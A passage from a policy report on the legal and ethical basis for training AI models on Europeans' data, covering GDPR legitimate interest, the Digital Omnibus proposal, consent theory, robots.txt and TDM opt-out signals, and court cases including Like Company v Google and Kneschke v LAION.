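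The ruling gives developers only limited help. It came in urgent proceedings, where a court makes only a summary assessment, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. Unlike an ordinary scraper, Meta also knew who its users were, could notify them in its apps and could give them a form for objecting. The patient in LAION-5B had no account with LAION, received no notice and found the pictures only by searching.

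### Sensitive data in a web crawl

A company that passes the three-step test may still break the law, because Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing "special categories" of data, such as health information and religious beliefs, unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest is not among the exceptions. The two most relevant to web data are explicit consent and data that are "manifestly made public by the data subject". Hong and colleagues point out that the second covers only what people have disclosed about themselves. It would cover a politician's announcement on television that she has cancer, but not her neighbour's post about it.

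Any large crawl contains many remarks like the neighbour's, and no filter catches them all. In 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Taken literally, the ruling would make it unlawful to train a general-purpose model on a broad crawl of the European web.

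The Cologne court avoided this result. It applied the exception for data that people have made public to what users post about themselves on public profiles. For posts about other people, it reasoned that the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks the company to remove the data. It took this idea from case law on search engines, which also cannot check every page for sensitive facts in advance.

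The comparison is sensible for collection, since Meta can't examine billions of posts any better than a search engine can. It is weaker after training, because a company can't easily remove a fact from a trained model, while a search engine can drop a link within hours of receiving a justified complaint. The approach also protects only people who know they are in the data.

### The Digital Omnibus

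The European Commission has proposed to settle both questions through its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover special categories of data.

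The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, first rejected Article 88c and then revived it. Its April 2026 draft opposed the article so plainly that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. The May draft also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that in June a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time and had the item taken off the agenda. By September, a leaked draft from Ireland, which held the Council's presidency, had restored the provision as Article 88bis. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions urged governments to reject it. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

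According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data without consent, on the basis of legitimate interest, to develop and operate an AI system or model. The balancing test would still apply, because the new provision refers to the GDPR article that contains it. Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal basis. A separate clause covers pseudonymised data.

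The exception for special categories is narrower. It covers only sensitive data that a company collected incidentally, rather than on purpose, and that remain in the training data. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The exception would cover a general web crawl that picks up the neighbour's remark about the politician's cancer, but not a company that scraped a cancer patients' forum to build a medical chatbot, because that company was seeking health data. The LAION photographs would probably count as incidental too. If the patient told a developer about them, the developer would have to delete them from its dataset and, if it could not remove them from the model, stop the model from reproducing them. That would give her more than LAION's reply did. But the duty begins when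 the developer finds the data, so much depends on how thoroughly it searches, and the CommonPool audit showed that a routine check can miss a lot.

Supporters of the change want legal certainty above all. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* calls the Commission's version a clearer legal basis for training, and stresses that companies would still have to inform people, collect no more data than they need and let people object. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, as Cornelißen notes, but the law on this is disputed. If the strict reading of Article 9 prevailed, many models that Europeans use every day could be unlawful, and it is reasonable to want legislators to resolve that instead of leaving it to scattered court cases.

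There is also an economic argument. A policy paper published by the Council of the EU warns that Europe lacks data for AI development while competitors elsewhere move faster, and that a patchwork of rules leaves valuable data unused. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that the EU's separate changes to the AI Act did little for innovation, so reforming data law matters even more for Europe's appeal as a place to do business. Article 88bis would make existing data less risky to use, though it would not create any new data. Small developers might benefit most from the lower risk, since they can least afford a long lawsuit.

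The Austrian privacy organisation noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the proposed text would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, so that companies' profits would typically prevail over people's right to data protection. The permission would extend to people who have never been customers of an AI company, and to chats and posts from decades ago. noyb considers the safeguards empty because they refer to duties and rights that already exist. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold the most data and have the capital to exploit it. It also objects to fast-tracking the proposal without assessing the effects on fundamental rights.

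"Automatically" seems too strong if, as Cornelißen reports, the balancing test survives. The European digital rights network EDRi (2026) made the point more carefully about the Commission's draft. It accepts that legitimate interest can be an adequate basis when companies apply all three steps properly, but fears that a special provision for AI would create a presumption that extensive reuse is lawful. That worry is realistic, because a judge who reads in the GDPR itself that AI development can rest on legitimate interest is less likely to find that a patient's or a teenager's interests outweigh the company's.

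noyb is largely right about the safeguards. People can already object, for reasons arising from their own situation, when a company processes their data on the basis of legitimate interest, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. Extending this right to other legal bases is a modest gain, and it doesn't help people who don't know that a company has their data.

Some governments have objected to giving AI its own rules. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected in March, Latvia warned that an AI-only exception for sensitive data would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses. For example, an insurer that analysed customers' records with ordinary statistics could face stricter rules than a competitor that did the same with AI. A paper from Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents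 the federal states, is highly critical of the Commission's changes to Article 9.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Germany's reported complaints concerned cookie rules, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote, whichever way it went, is little evidence of its views on AI training.

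None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. A draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Until a final text takes effect, developers who train on Europeans' data without consent must pass the three-step test under the current GDPR, and for sensitive data they also depend on other courts agreeing with the Cologne court.

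## Consent, and opt-outs on the web

When developers rely on legitimate interest instead of consent, how much people lose depends on what consent requires and how well a right to opt out can replace it.

### What makes consent valid

Research ethics and the GDPR set similar conditions for valid consent. It must be informed, so the person has to know who will use the data, for what purpose and with what risks. A photographer who accepts terms that let a website "improve its services" probably doesn't realize that her pictures may train an image generator. Consent must also be voluntary. If an employer asks to train a model on its staff's emails, few employees will feel free to refuse. Consent must be specific to a use. The patient whose photographs turned up in LAION-5B had agreed to them only as part of her treatment. Finally, people must be able to withdraw their consent.

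Revocability is the hardest condition of consent to meet in AI training. A developer can delete a record from its dataset and leave it out of the next model, but the current model may have memorised it. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. An honest consent form would state that withdrawing a record may not remove what a model has already learned from it.

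Specific consent covers one described project, such as training a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. It is easy to understand, but a hospital that wants to train a second model has to contact every patient again. Broad consent covers a range of future projects within stated limits, such as any medical research that an ethics committee approves. Biobanks, which store tissue samples for decades, use broad consent because they cannot list their projects in advance. Participants therefore know less about what they are agreeing to, and those who signed a biobank's form in 2005 would not have had language models in mind.

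Dynamic consent gives people an online account where they can accept or refuse each new project and change earlier answers. It comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it relies on people to keep answering requests, and the organisers still have to decide what to do about those who don't.

Presumed consent treats people as having agreed unless they object. Its defenders think this is reasonable when most people would agree, have heard about the use and can easily refuse. Critics reply that someone who never saw the notice has not agreed. Presumed consent is not valid under EU data protection law, and the Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. An opt-out can still be a useful safeguard, but the developer needs a separate legal ground for using personal data.

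### The argument for requiring consent

The argument that AI training requires consent has three premises.

1. People have a claim over how others use information about them.
2. Training an AI model is a new use of that information.
3. Only consent can license a new use.

If all three are true, nobody may train a model on information about people without asking them.

The best objection to the claim over information is that facts about one person are usually facts about other people too. A woman who writes a memoir about growing up with an alcoholic father reveals a lot about him. If he could forbid it, she could not tell her own story, and biographers and journalists would face similar restrictions. It seems right to reply that a claim need not be a veto, and that the father may be owed only a good reason for the publication and some care with the details. But this reply weakens the argument,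 because a good reason might then be enough to justify training as well.

Those who deny that training is a new use compare it with ordinary learning. A dermatologist who has seen a thousand rashes recognises the next one more quickly, and nobody thinks she should have asked those patients for permission to learn from them. But she has a duty of confidentiality and treats people herself, whereas a model can memorise a passage word for word and its developer may sell access to millions of strangers.

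How far training departs from the data's original purpose depends on the model. A hospital that trains a small model on its own records to predict which patients will need to return stays close to that purpose, while a company that trains a general chatbot on posts from a depression forum does not. The GDPR also treats this as a matter of degree. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, an organisation has to consider the link between the two, the context in which the data was collected, its sensitivity, the consequences for people and any safeguards.

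In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue that consent cannot protect privacy in the way people expect. They describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice short enough to read leaves out details that matter, while a complete one is too long and technical for most people. AI training makes this worse because the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the ways others will use it.

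Barocas and Nissenbaum also point out that a few people's consent can expose everyone else. Suppose that 5% of a shop's customers tell it they are pregnant. The shop can learn what pregnant customers tend to buy, and then guess which of the other 95% are pregnant, so refusing to share gives a customer little protection. Barocas and Nissenbaum would still keep consent, but they argue that it works only against a background of rules that already exclude unacceptable uses. A patient can sign a short form before surgery because medical ethics and professional training cover most of what the form leaves out.

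A defender of consent can accept nearly all of this, because it shows only that consent is not sufficient, not that developers can do without it. If a company cannot explain a use well enough for people to agree to it, perhaps it should choose a narrower use. Refusing also keeps a person's own words out of the model, so nobody can extract them, although the model may still support guesses about that person based on other people's data.

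Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues (2013) challenge the premise more directly in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*. A learning health care system continually studies its own care to improve it. They argue that patients have a duty to contribute to this learning because they benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. The framework's six other duties fall on clinicians, researchers and institutions, and include respecting patients' rights and not imposing risks unrelated to their treatment.

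A duty to contribute doesn't give anyone the right to take the contribution without consent. A rich man may have a duty to give to charity, but a charity can't take his money without his permission. Supporters could answer that governments collect taxes without each taxpayer's consent, and that a fair health system with proper oversight is more like a government than a thief. This is a good answer for a public hospital whose patients will get better care, but it is much less convincing for a company that buys the records to build a product those patients may never use or be able to afford.

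Using personal information without consent can therefore sometimes be justified. Doctors report certain infectious diseases without asking the patient, and few people object. But anyone who trains on personal information without consent should be able to point to a substitute, such as a fair return to the people concerned, very low risk or independent oversight. On the web, developers mostly point to the opportunity to opt out.

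### How a website opts out

An opt-out signal is a notice, usually machine-readable, that a site or work is not to be used for AI training. The commonest form is a few lines in robots.txt, a plain text file that site owners have used since the 1990s to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. A recipe blog might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /drafts/

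User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The asterisk in the top group stands for any crawler the file does not name elsewhere. These crawlers may visit everything except the drafts. The Content-Signal line, a format the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, allows them to use the pages for search but not for AI training. The middle group bars two crawlers, OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, from the whole site. Owners can block by name only the crawlers they have heard of, so a new company's crawler would fall under the asterisk.

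The last group is meant to solve that problem. Its name stands for a purpose, AI training, instead of a crawler, so one rule can cover many companies. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, traces it to a draft standard that an Anthropic employee submitted on 30 October. Because Google's software discards lines it does not recognise, the draft uses the familiar "Allow" and "Disallow" under a new name. A site that blocks all crawlers with an asterisk would still need to add the group to use this signal.

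Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed the proposal, but Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that they have promised to honour it on different timelines. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet doing so at the start of November. The scope also differs, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google will also apply the signal to "grounding", in which its Gemini chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

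The TDM Reservation Protocol is a separate format for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. A site reserves its rights by setting "tdm-reservation" to 1 in a small file, in the header its server sends with each page, or in the page's code. It can also link to its licensing terms. Because the header or code is sent with the page, the owner can reserve a single article more easily than with robots.txt. Few sites have adopted the protocol.

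### Permission by default in the EU

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive gives these signals legal force in the EU. It lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved this use. For online material, the reservation should take an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with these reservations.

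The rule does not define an appropriate form. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, compares national versions of the rule. Germany accepts only machine-readable reservations for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia requires no particular form. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while one in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. The European Commission ended a consultation on opt-out formats in January 2026 but by October had not published a list of the formats it recognises.

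*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends opt-outs as a compromise. Biga argues that if developers needed a licence for every item, many could not get the data, and countries with strict rules would lack models that understand their language and culture. He says authors keep some control because they can opt out, and copyright still applies to what a model produces, but the system needs standard, machine-readable opt-outs. His argument about licences is strong for a forgotten web page whose author nobody can find, but weaker for a large newspaper, which a developer can easily contact.

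The person who controls the opt-out signal may be neither the author nor the data subject. The woman at the market stall cannot edit the robots.txt file of the website that shows her picture, and the photographer may not be able to either. A member of a depression forum depends on whoever runs the forum to opt out. Article 4 also covers only copyright and related rights, so the lack of an opt-out on a site does not give a developer a legal basis under the GDPR for using the personal data there.

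### How many sites opt out

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), the best-known early measurement, audited 14,000 web domains behind three collections of training text. It examined each site's robots.txt file and terms of service, using archived copies to track changes. In a single year, full robots.txt bans came to cover about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, 26.5% had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

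That audit predates Content Signals and most of today's AI crawlers, and it covered only text. For images, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied samples of CommonPool with English captions. They searched for copyright notices in the caption, in any text visible in the picture, and in the copyright field of the metadata that cameras and editing software attach to a file. Of the 47.7 million images in the larger sample that could still be downloaded, 1.22 million (2.55%) had notices, which suggests about 122 million in the full dataset.

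The three searches found almost entirely different images. In the smaller sample, the separate counts add up to 123,843 and cover 123,096 distinct images, so at most 747 images had a notice in more than one place. A developer who checked only captions would have missed over 90% of the images with notices.

Watermarks were more common and harder to detect. The researchers labelled 955 random images by hand and found watermarks on 106, or about 11%. They tried four automatic detectors. One caught 96% of the watermarks in a standard test set but only 52% of those in CommonPool, and more than half of the CommonPool images it flagged had no watermark. It often mistook other text in an image for a watermark.

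A copyright notice or watermark is not necessarily a refusal. It means that someone claims the work, and some photographers set their cameras to add the notice automatically. Terms of service are more explicit. About 60% of the images from the 50 largest domains came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping, though few of those terms mention AI. But nearly half of the images from these domains were hosted by content delivery networks or website hosting services, whose terms may differ from those of the site that displayed the images. CommonPool records the address of each image but not of the page it appeared on, so nobody can tell from the dataset alone which site's terms to check.

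Lee and colleagues also found many images on domains that now block CCBot, although Common Crawl respects robots.txt. They suspect that the owners added the block after Common Crawl had archived their pages. Alternatively, Common Crawl may have visited an open page that displayed an image from a domain that blocks it. Either way, CommonPool's download script does not identify itself as an AI crawler by default, so a rule against GPTBot or CCBot does not stop it from downloading the images.

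The researchers recommend a single recognised channel for consent, and prefer an opt-in to an opt-out because many people don't know that anyone is scraping their work. A single channel would help with the problem they measured. An opt-in would protect more people, but would exclude work by the many authors who would not mind its use but never opt in.

### Who sets the signals

Lawenda carried out a much larger survey. In October 2026 he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. His software looked for Content Signals, the TDM Reservation Protocol, robots.txt rules that bar AI crawlers by name, and other opt-outs. To try to find out who had written each opt-out, it compared the files with the templates of known companies. A language model independently labelled 300 sites, and its judgement of whether a site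 opted out matched the software's for 299 of them.

45,837 sites opted out, and the share of sites that did so ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Depending on the country, between 15% and 78% of opt-outs came from the default settings of a platform or hosting provider, which had added the signal without the site owner asking for it.

| Company | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites that opt out |
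|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops | On unless the shop changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a platform for Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | On unless the shop changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare | Off until the owner turns on its managed robots.txt | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

The e-commerce platform Shoptet added its opt-out line to robots.txt in August or September 2026. This accounts for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list, and without it the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. In a statistical comparison, platforms accounted for about 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates. Czech shopkeepers are probably no more hostile to AI than German ones, but they use different software.

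Lawenda calls it "delegated consent" when a platform or other intermediary sets a consent signal on behalf of its users. This can protect a potter who sells mugs online and has never heard of robots.txt, but it can also go against her wishes if she wants AI models to include information about her mugs. Lawenda suggests that platforms could tell site owners about the default, or ask each owner to choose when they set up a site. Asking would make the signal a much better record of what owners want, though some would click through the question without reading it.

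The law is unsettled on whether a default counts as the rightsholder's own reservation. When a platform sets no such default and the shopkeeper does nothing, the EU rule treats that silence as permission. It would therefore be odd to require a deliberate choice before accepting a refusal, as a developer would if it ignored Shoptet's signal on the grounds that the shopkeeper never chose it.

Sites on a list of the world's most visited were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. Perhaps large sites have staff who handle opt-outs, or small ones want AI systems to mention them. Lawenda did not ask the owners, so the data don't establish the reason.

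### Why Common Crawl lists miss refusals

Researchers who measure opt-outs often take their list of sites from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it rarely appear in the archive or on the list. This method therefore misses many of the sites it is meant to count.

Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of all Slovak domains and reached 7,787 of them. Of those on the Common Crawl list, 2.94% opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. The true Slovak rate was therefore about 4.30%, and the list understated it by roughly a third. Blocks against CCBot explain the gap. When he left these out, the rates were 2.59% on the list and 2.03% off it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

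The list also exaggerated the role of platforms, because Shoptet's signal does not block CCBot and its shops therefore stay on the list. Platform defaults produced 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason. But some companies block AI crawlers in their networks, which leaves no trace in the files Lawenda collected. Only Slovakia publishes its full register, so nobody yet knows how large these errors are in the other four countries.

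### Whether crawlers comply

A robots.txt file is a request, and a crawler that ignores it can still download the page. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) used their university's web logs to track 130 self-identified bots over 40 days while changing the robots.txt rules. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

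The study covers one institution and predates the latest promises from AI companies, so it does not show how OpenAI's or Google's crawlers behave today. It probably understates the wider problem, because visits by scrapers disguised as ordinary browsers are hard to attribute. Common Crawl seems to comply with opt-outs better. In the Slovak sample, only 0.35% of the sites on its list blocked its crawler, compared with 2.75% of the others, as one would expect if the crawler obeys those blocks.

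Site owners who don't trust crawlers to comply can use a technical barrier, such as a login page, a paywall or Cloudflare's network blocking. These barriers stop many crawlers but can also keep out readers, researchers and archives. According to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*, the new shared signal concerns how companies use content, not whether their bots can reach it, so it can't replace these barriers. An owner can look for GPTBot's visits in a server log but can't tell from the log whether OpenAI trained on the page.

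### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is now considering its first case on generative AI, which may settle some of these questions. A Hungarian publisher of news websites, Like Company, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It accuses Google of training on its articles and reproducing them in Gemini's answers. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

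On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they not answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) cites the lack of evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relies on a press publishers' right that covers only the "online use" of their publications, and in his view training is not an online use.

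Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. He warns that he may refine some of his views on such hypothetical matters in later cases, so this point is not settled, even though it favours developers.

According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), the permission does not let developers take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. Developers must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a suitable way to opt out, as well as Google-Extended, the name that sites use in robots.txt to refuse AI uses by Google. Even a sentence in a site's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. That condition becomes easier to meet as language models improve, so many of the terms of service in the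 CommonPool study could eventually gain legal force.

Szpunar points to the AI Act's training summaries as a way for publishers to check whether a developer respected their opt-out, but the large developers' summaries do not name the sites crawled.

Szpunar's main advice concerns Gemini's answers to questions about the news, which it can write using articles retrieved from the web. He argues that this can infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot got around a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer copies the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Merely reporting the facts does not infringe that right. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against it.

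The publisher, Like Company, gave only one example, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. It had published an article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thinks this probably did not infringe the publisher's right, because an answer whose details are invented copies little of the original. The Budapest court had described the chatbot's text as "partially identical" to the publisher's website, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025).

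Google had also argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. Szpunar rejects this. In his view, a publisher who stays silent permits a company to train on an article, because the directive provides for that, but does not permit a chatbot to copy the article's wording into its answers.

His opinion does not bind the judges, who are deliberating and have not announced a date for their judgment. The ruling will concern the rights of publishers and perhaps authors. The singer, as the data subject, would have to rely on data protection law to object to the false details Gemini generated about his dolphins.

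## Datasets curated by non-profits and institutions

Google crawls the web itself, but many developers start with institutional datasets, which are of three kinds. Common Crawl and LAION collect pages or links from the open web and let anyone download them. The makers of the Common Pile and Harvard's Institutional Books choose works whose licence or age allows reuse. The teams behind MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, and UK Biobank, a health study of half a million volunteers, give access only to researchers they have approved.

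| Arrangement | Examples | Who can get the data | What the curator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open redistribution | Common Crawl, LAION-5B, the Pile | Anyone | Mainly quality, and for crawlers the site's robots.txt file |
| Selection by rights | Common Pile, Institutional Books | Anyone, sometimes after accepting terms | The licence or copyright status of the works |
| Gated access | MIMIC, UK Biobank | Approved researchers | The applicant, and sometimes the project |

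### Open redistribution

The software entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007 to give researchers and start-ups a copy of the web like those that only search companies had. By 2024, more than 10,000 academic studies had cited it. A shared archive can also spare websites some traffic, because research groups can download one crawl instead of each visiting every page. But Common Crawl's copy of the web is far from complete. Lawenda found that the crawls of July to September 2026 covered 13.4% of registered German domains and 23.7% of Slovak ones.

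LAION, which released LAION-5B, builds its datasets from Common Crawl. Its first, a set of 400 million captioned images from 2021, was meant to recreate the unpublished data OpenAI had used to train CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. LAION's software searched Common Crawl's pages for images with alt text, downloaded them, and used CLIP to discard those that did not match their captions. LAION kept the web address and caption of each remaining image, but not the image itself.

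The research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection of text from 22 sources, at the end of 2020. It chose the sources more for their variety than for their licences. One source, Books3, contained pirated novels. Another was the private email of employees at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A US regulator had published the emails during its investigation. The employees had not agreed to that publication or to the use of their emails in the Pile.

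### The Atlantic's investigation of Common Crawl

In November 2025 The Atlantic published *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, in which the journalist Alex Reisner accused Common Crawl of misleading publishers. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run a script that hides the text from anyone without a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler does not run the script, so it saves the full article.

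Reisner also found that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles when the articles were still in its archives. The search tool on its website showed no entries for some of these publishers, although developers could still download their pages. He reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each donated $250,000 to Common Crawl in 2023. Until that year, nearly all its money had come from the Elbaz family's foundation.

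Common Crawl replied that its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, does not log in to websites and uses no method to get around access restrictions. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the archive's file format was not designed to allow deletions.

Both accounts of the paywalls can be true. The publisher's server sends the article to anyone who requests it, so the text is reachable, but the publisher plainly does not mean to give it away. Publishers could solve this by checking for a subscription before sending the text, though many want search engines to read the whole article. The complaint about removals is more serious. A publisher that searched for its own site and found nothing had no reason to keep asking for removal. If old files really can't be changed, Common Crawl could still publish a list of withdrawn pages for developers to skip.

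### The data laundering charge

Critics say that non-profits help companies obtain data the companies could not easily have collected themselves. The writer and technologist Andy Baio made the best-known version of this charge in *AI Data Laundering* (2022). He argued that a company supports academics or a non-profit, who collect data under the more generous rules for research, and the company then uses that data in a commercial product. His main example was the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI helped to fund the dataset LAION-5B, paid for the computing power to train Stable Diffusion on it, and sold access to the finished model.

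LAION publishes the web address of every image, so the comparison with money laundering, which hides where money came from, is only partly right. But the limit on the permission gets lost. In the EU, a research exception covers the copies that the research organisation makes. A company that later downloads the same images makes new copies, so it needs its own legal ground and has to respect opt-outs. If nobody checks, the company can easily treat the dataset as already cleared.

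Opt-outs can also fail because of an intermediary. Lawenda found that among sites that opt out by barring AI crawlers by name, only 18% in Hungary and 53% in Poland also bar Common Crawl's. A newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawler but not Common Crawl's leaves its articles in an archive that OpenAI can download. These percentages are probably too low, since Lawenda's lists came from Common Crawl and omit many sites that block it, but many owners who opted out still don't block Common Crawl.

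Defenders of open datasets reply that outsiders can inspect them, unlike the private datasets behind commercial models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, removing 2,236 links it had identified with help from child protection groups and the Stanford team. Because Books3 was searchable, authors learned that developers had trained on their novels, and a patient found her medical photographs by searching LAION-5B.

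This is a strong argument for openness, but not for collecting the material without permission. The Stanford report came 21 months after LAION-5B's release, long after Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on it. A curator could let auditors examine a dataset before releasing it to everyone. Still, if a company is going to train on a web crawl, the public is better off when outsiders can examine it.

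A curator's non-profit status is therefore weak evidence that its data are acceptable. The status can bring a dataset under a copyright exception, but a leaked medical photograph is just as sensitive in a non-profit's dataset, and the GDPR applies to charities as well as companies. A non-profit may also have kept poor records of where its data came from. A developer still has to check authorisation, sensitivity and provenance for its own use.

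### Kneschke v LAION

Since 2023, German courts have been considering how far the copyright exception goes, in a case the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION. He had found his pictures in its dataset and asked LAION to remove them. LAION answered that it "only maintains a database containing links to image files", according to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024).

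The case therefore concerns the copy LAION made while building the dataset. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, published a translation of the court's press release as *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). According to the release, LAION downloaded a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website in the second half of 2021 so that its software could compare the picture with its caption. The agency's site prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

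Two exceptions in German copyright law could excuse the download. Section 44b is Germany's version of the EU's general text and data mining exception, which rightsholders can opt out of in machine-readable form. Section 60d lets non-commercial research organisations copy works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because of the research exception. It considered LAION's work non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away. PetaPixel quotes the court as calling later use by commercial companies "irrelevant". The judges also suggested in passing that an opt-out in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since software could by then understand such sentences.

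On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal, and held that both exceptions applied. Its reasoning on the general exception had two main steps:

1. **Whether LAION was mining data.** Section 44b covers automated analysis that yields information. Software that checks whether a caption fits a picture produces information about that pair, so the download qualified. The court did not need to decide whether training a model is also data mining.
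2. **Whether the agency had opted out.** It was not enough that a machine could capture the agency's sentence as text. As Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026) explains, a machine had to be able to interpret it in an automated process. Kneschke had not shown that this was possible in late 2021.

This second step depends heavily on the date of the crawl. A language model can now read the agency's ban easily, so the ban would probably pass Advocate General Szpunar's test for opt-outs in ordinary language. The same words might therefore have no effect on a crawl from 2021 but bind a developer who crawls the site today.

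Under the research exception, the court regarded building the dataset as a methodical process that could later lead to new knowledge. It did not object to commercial use, because openly published results are also available to companies. It also found that the copying did not unduly harm Kneschke's interests. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* (2025) notes that the ruling does not cover liability for later training a model on the dataset.

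Section 60d guards against something like data laundering. It excludes a research organisation if a company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. The Regional Court found that Kneschke had not shown this for LAION. This is hard to show when the dataset is open, because a company that downloads it on the same day as everyone else has no preferential access. The rule can stop a company from using a university to collect data for its private use, but not from funding a public dataset that only a few firms have enough computing power to exploit fully.

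The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal because the legal questions were fundamentally important, according to heise online's *AI Training*. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the appeal on 3 September 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, so LAION needs an exception. He stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained on it.

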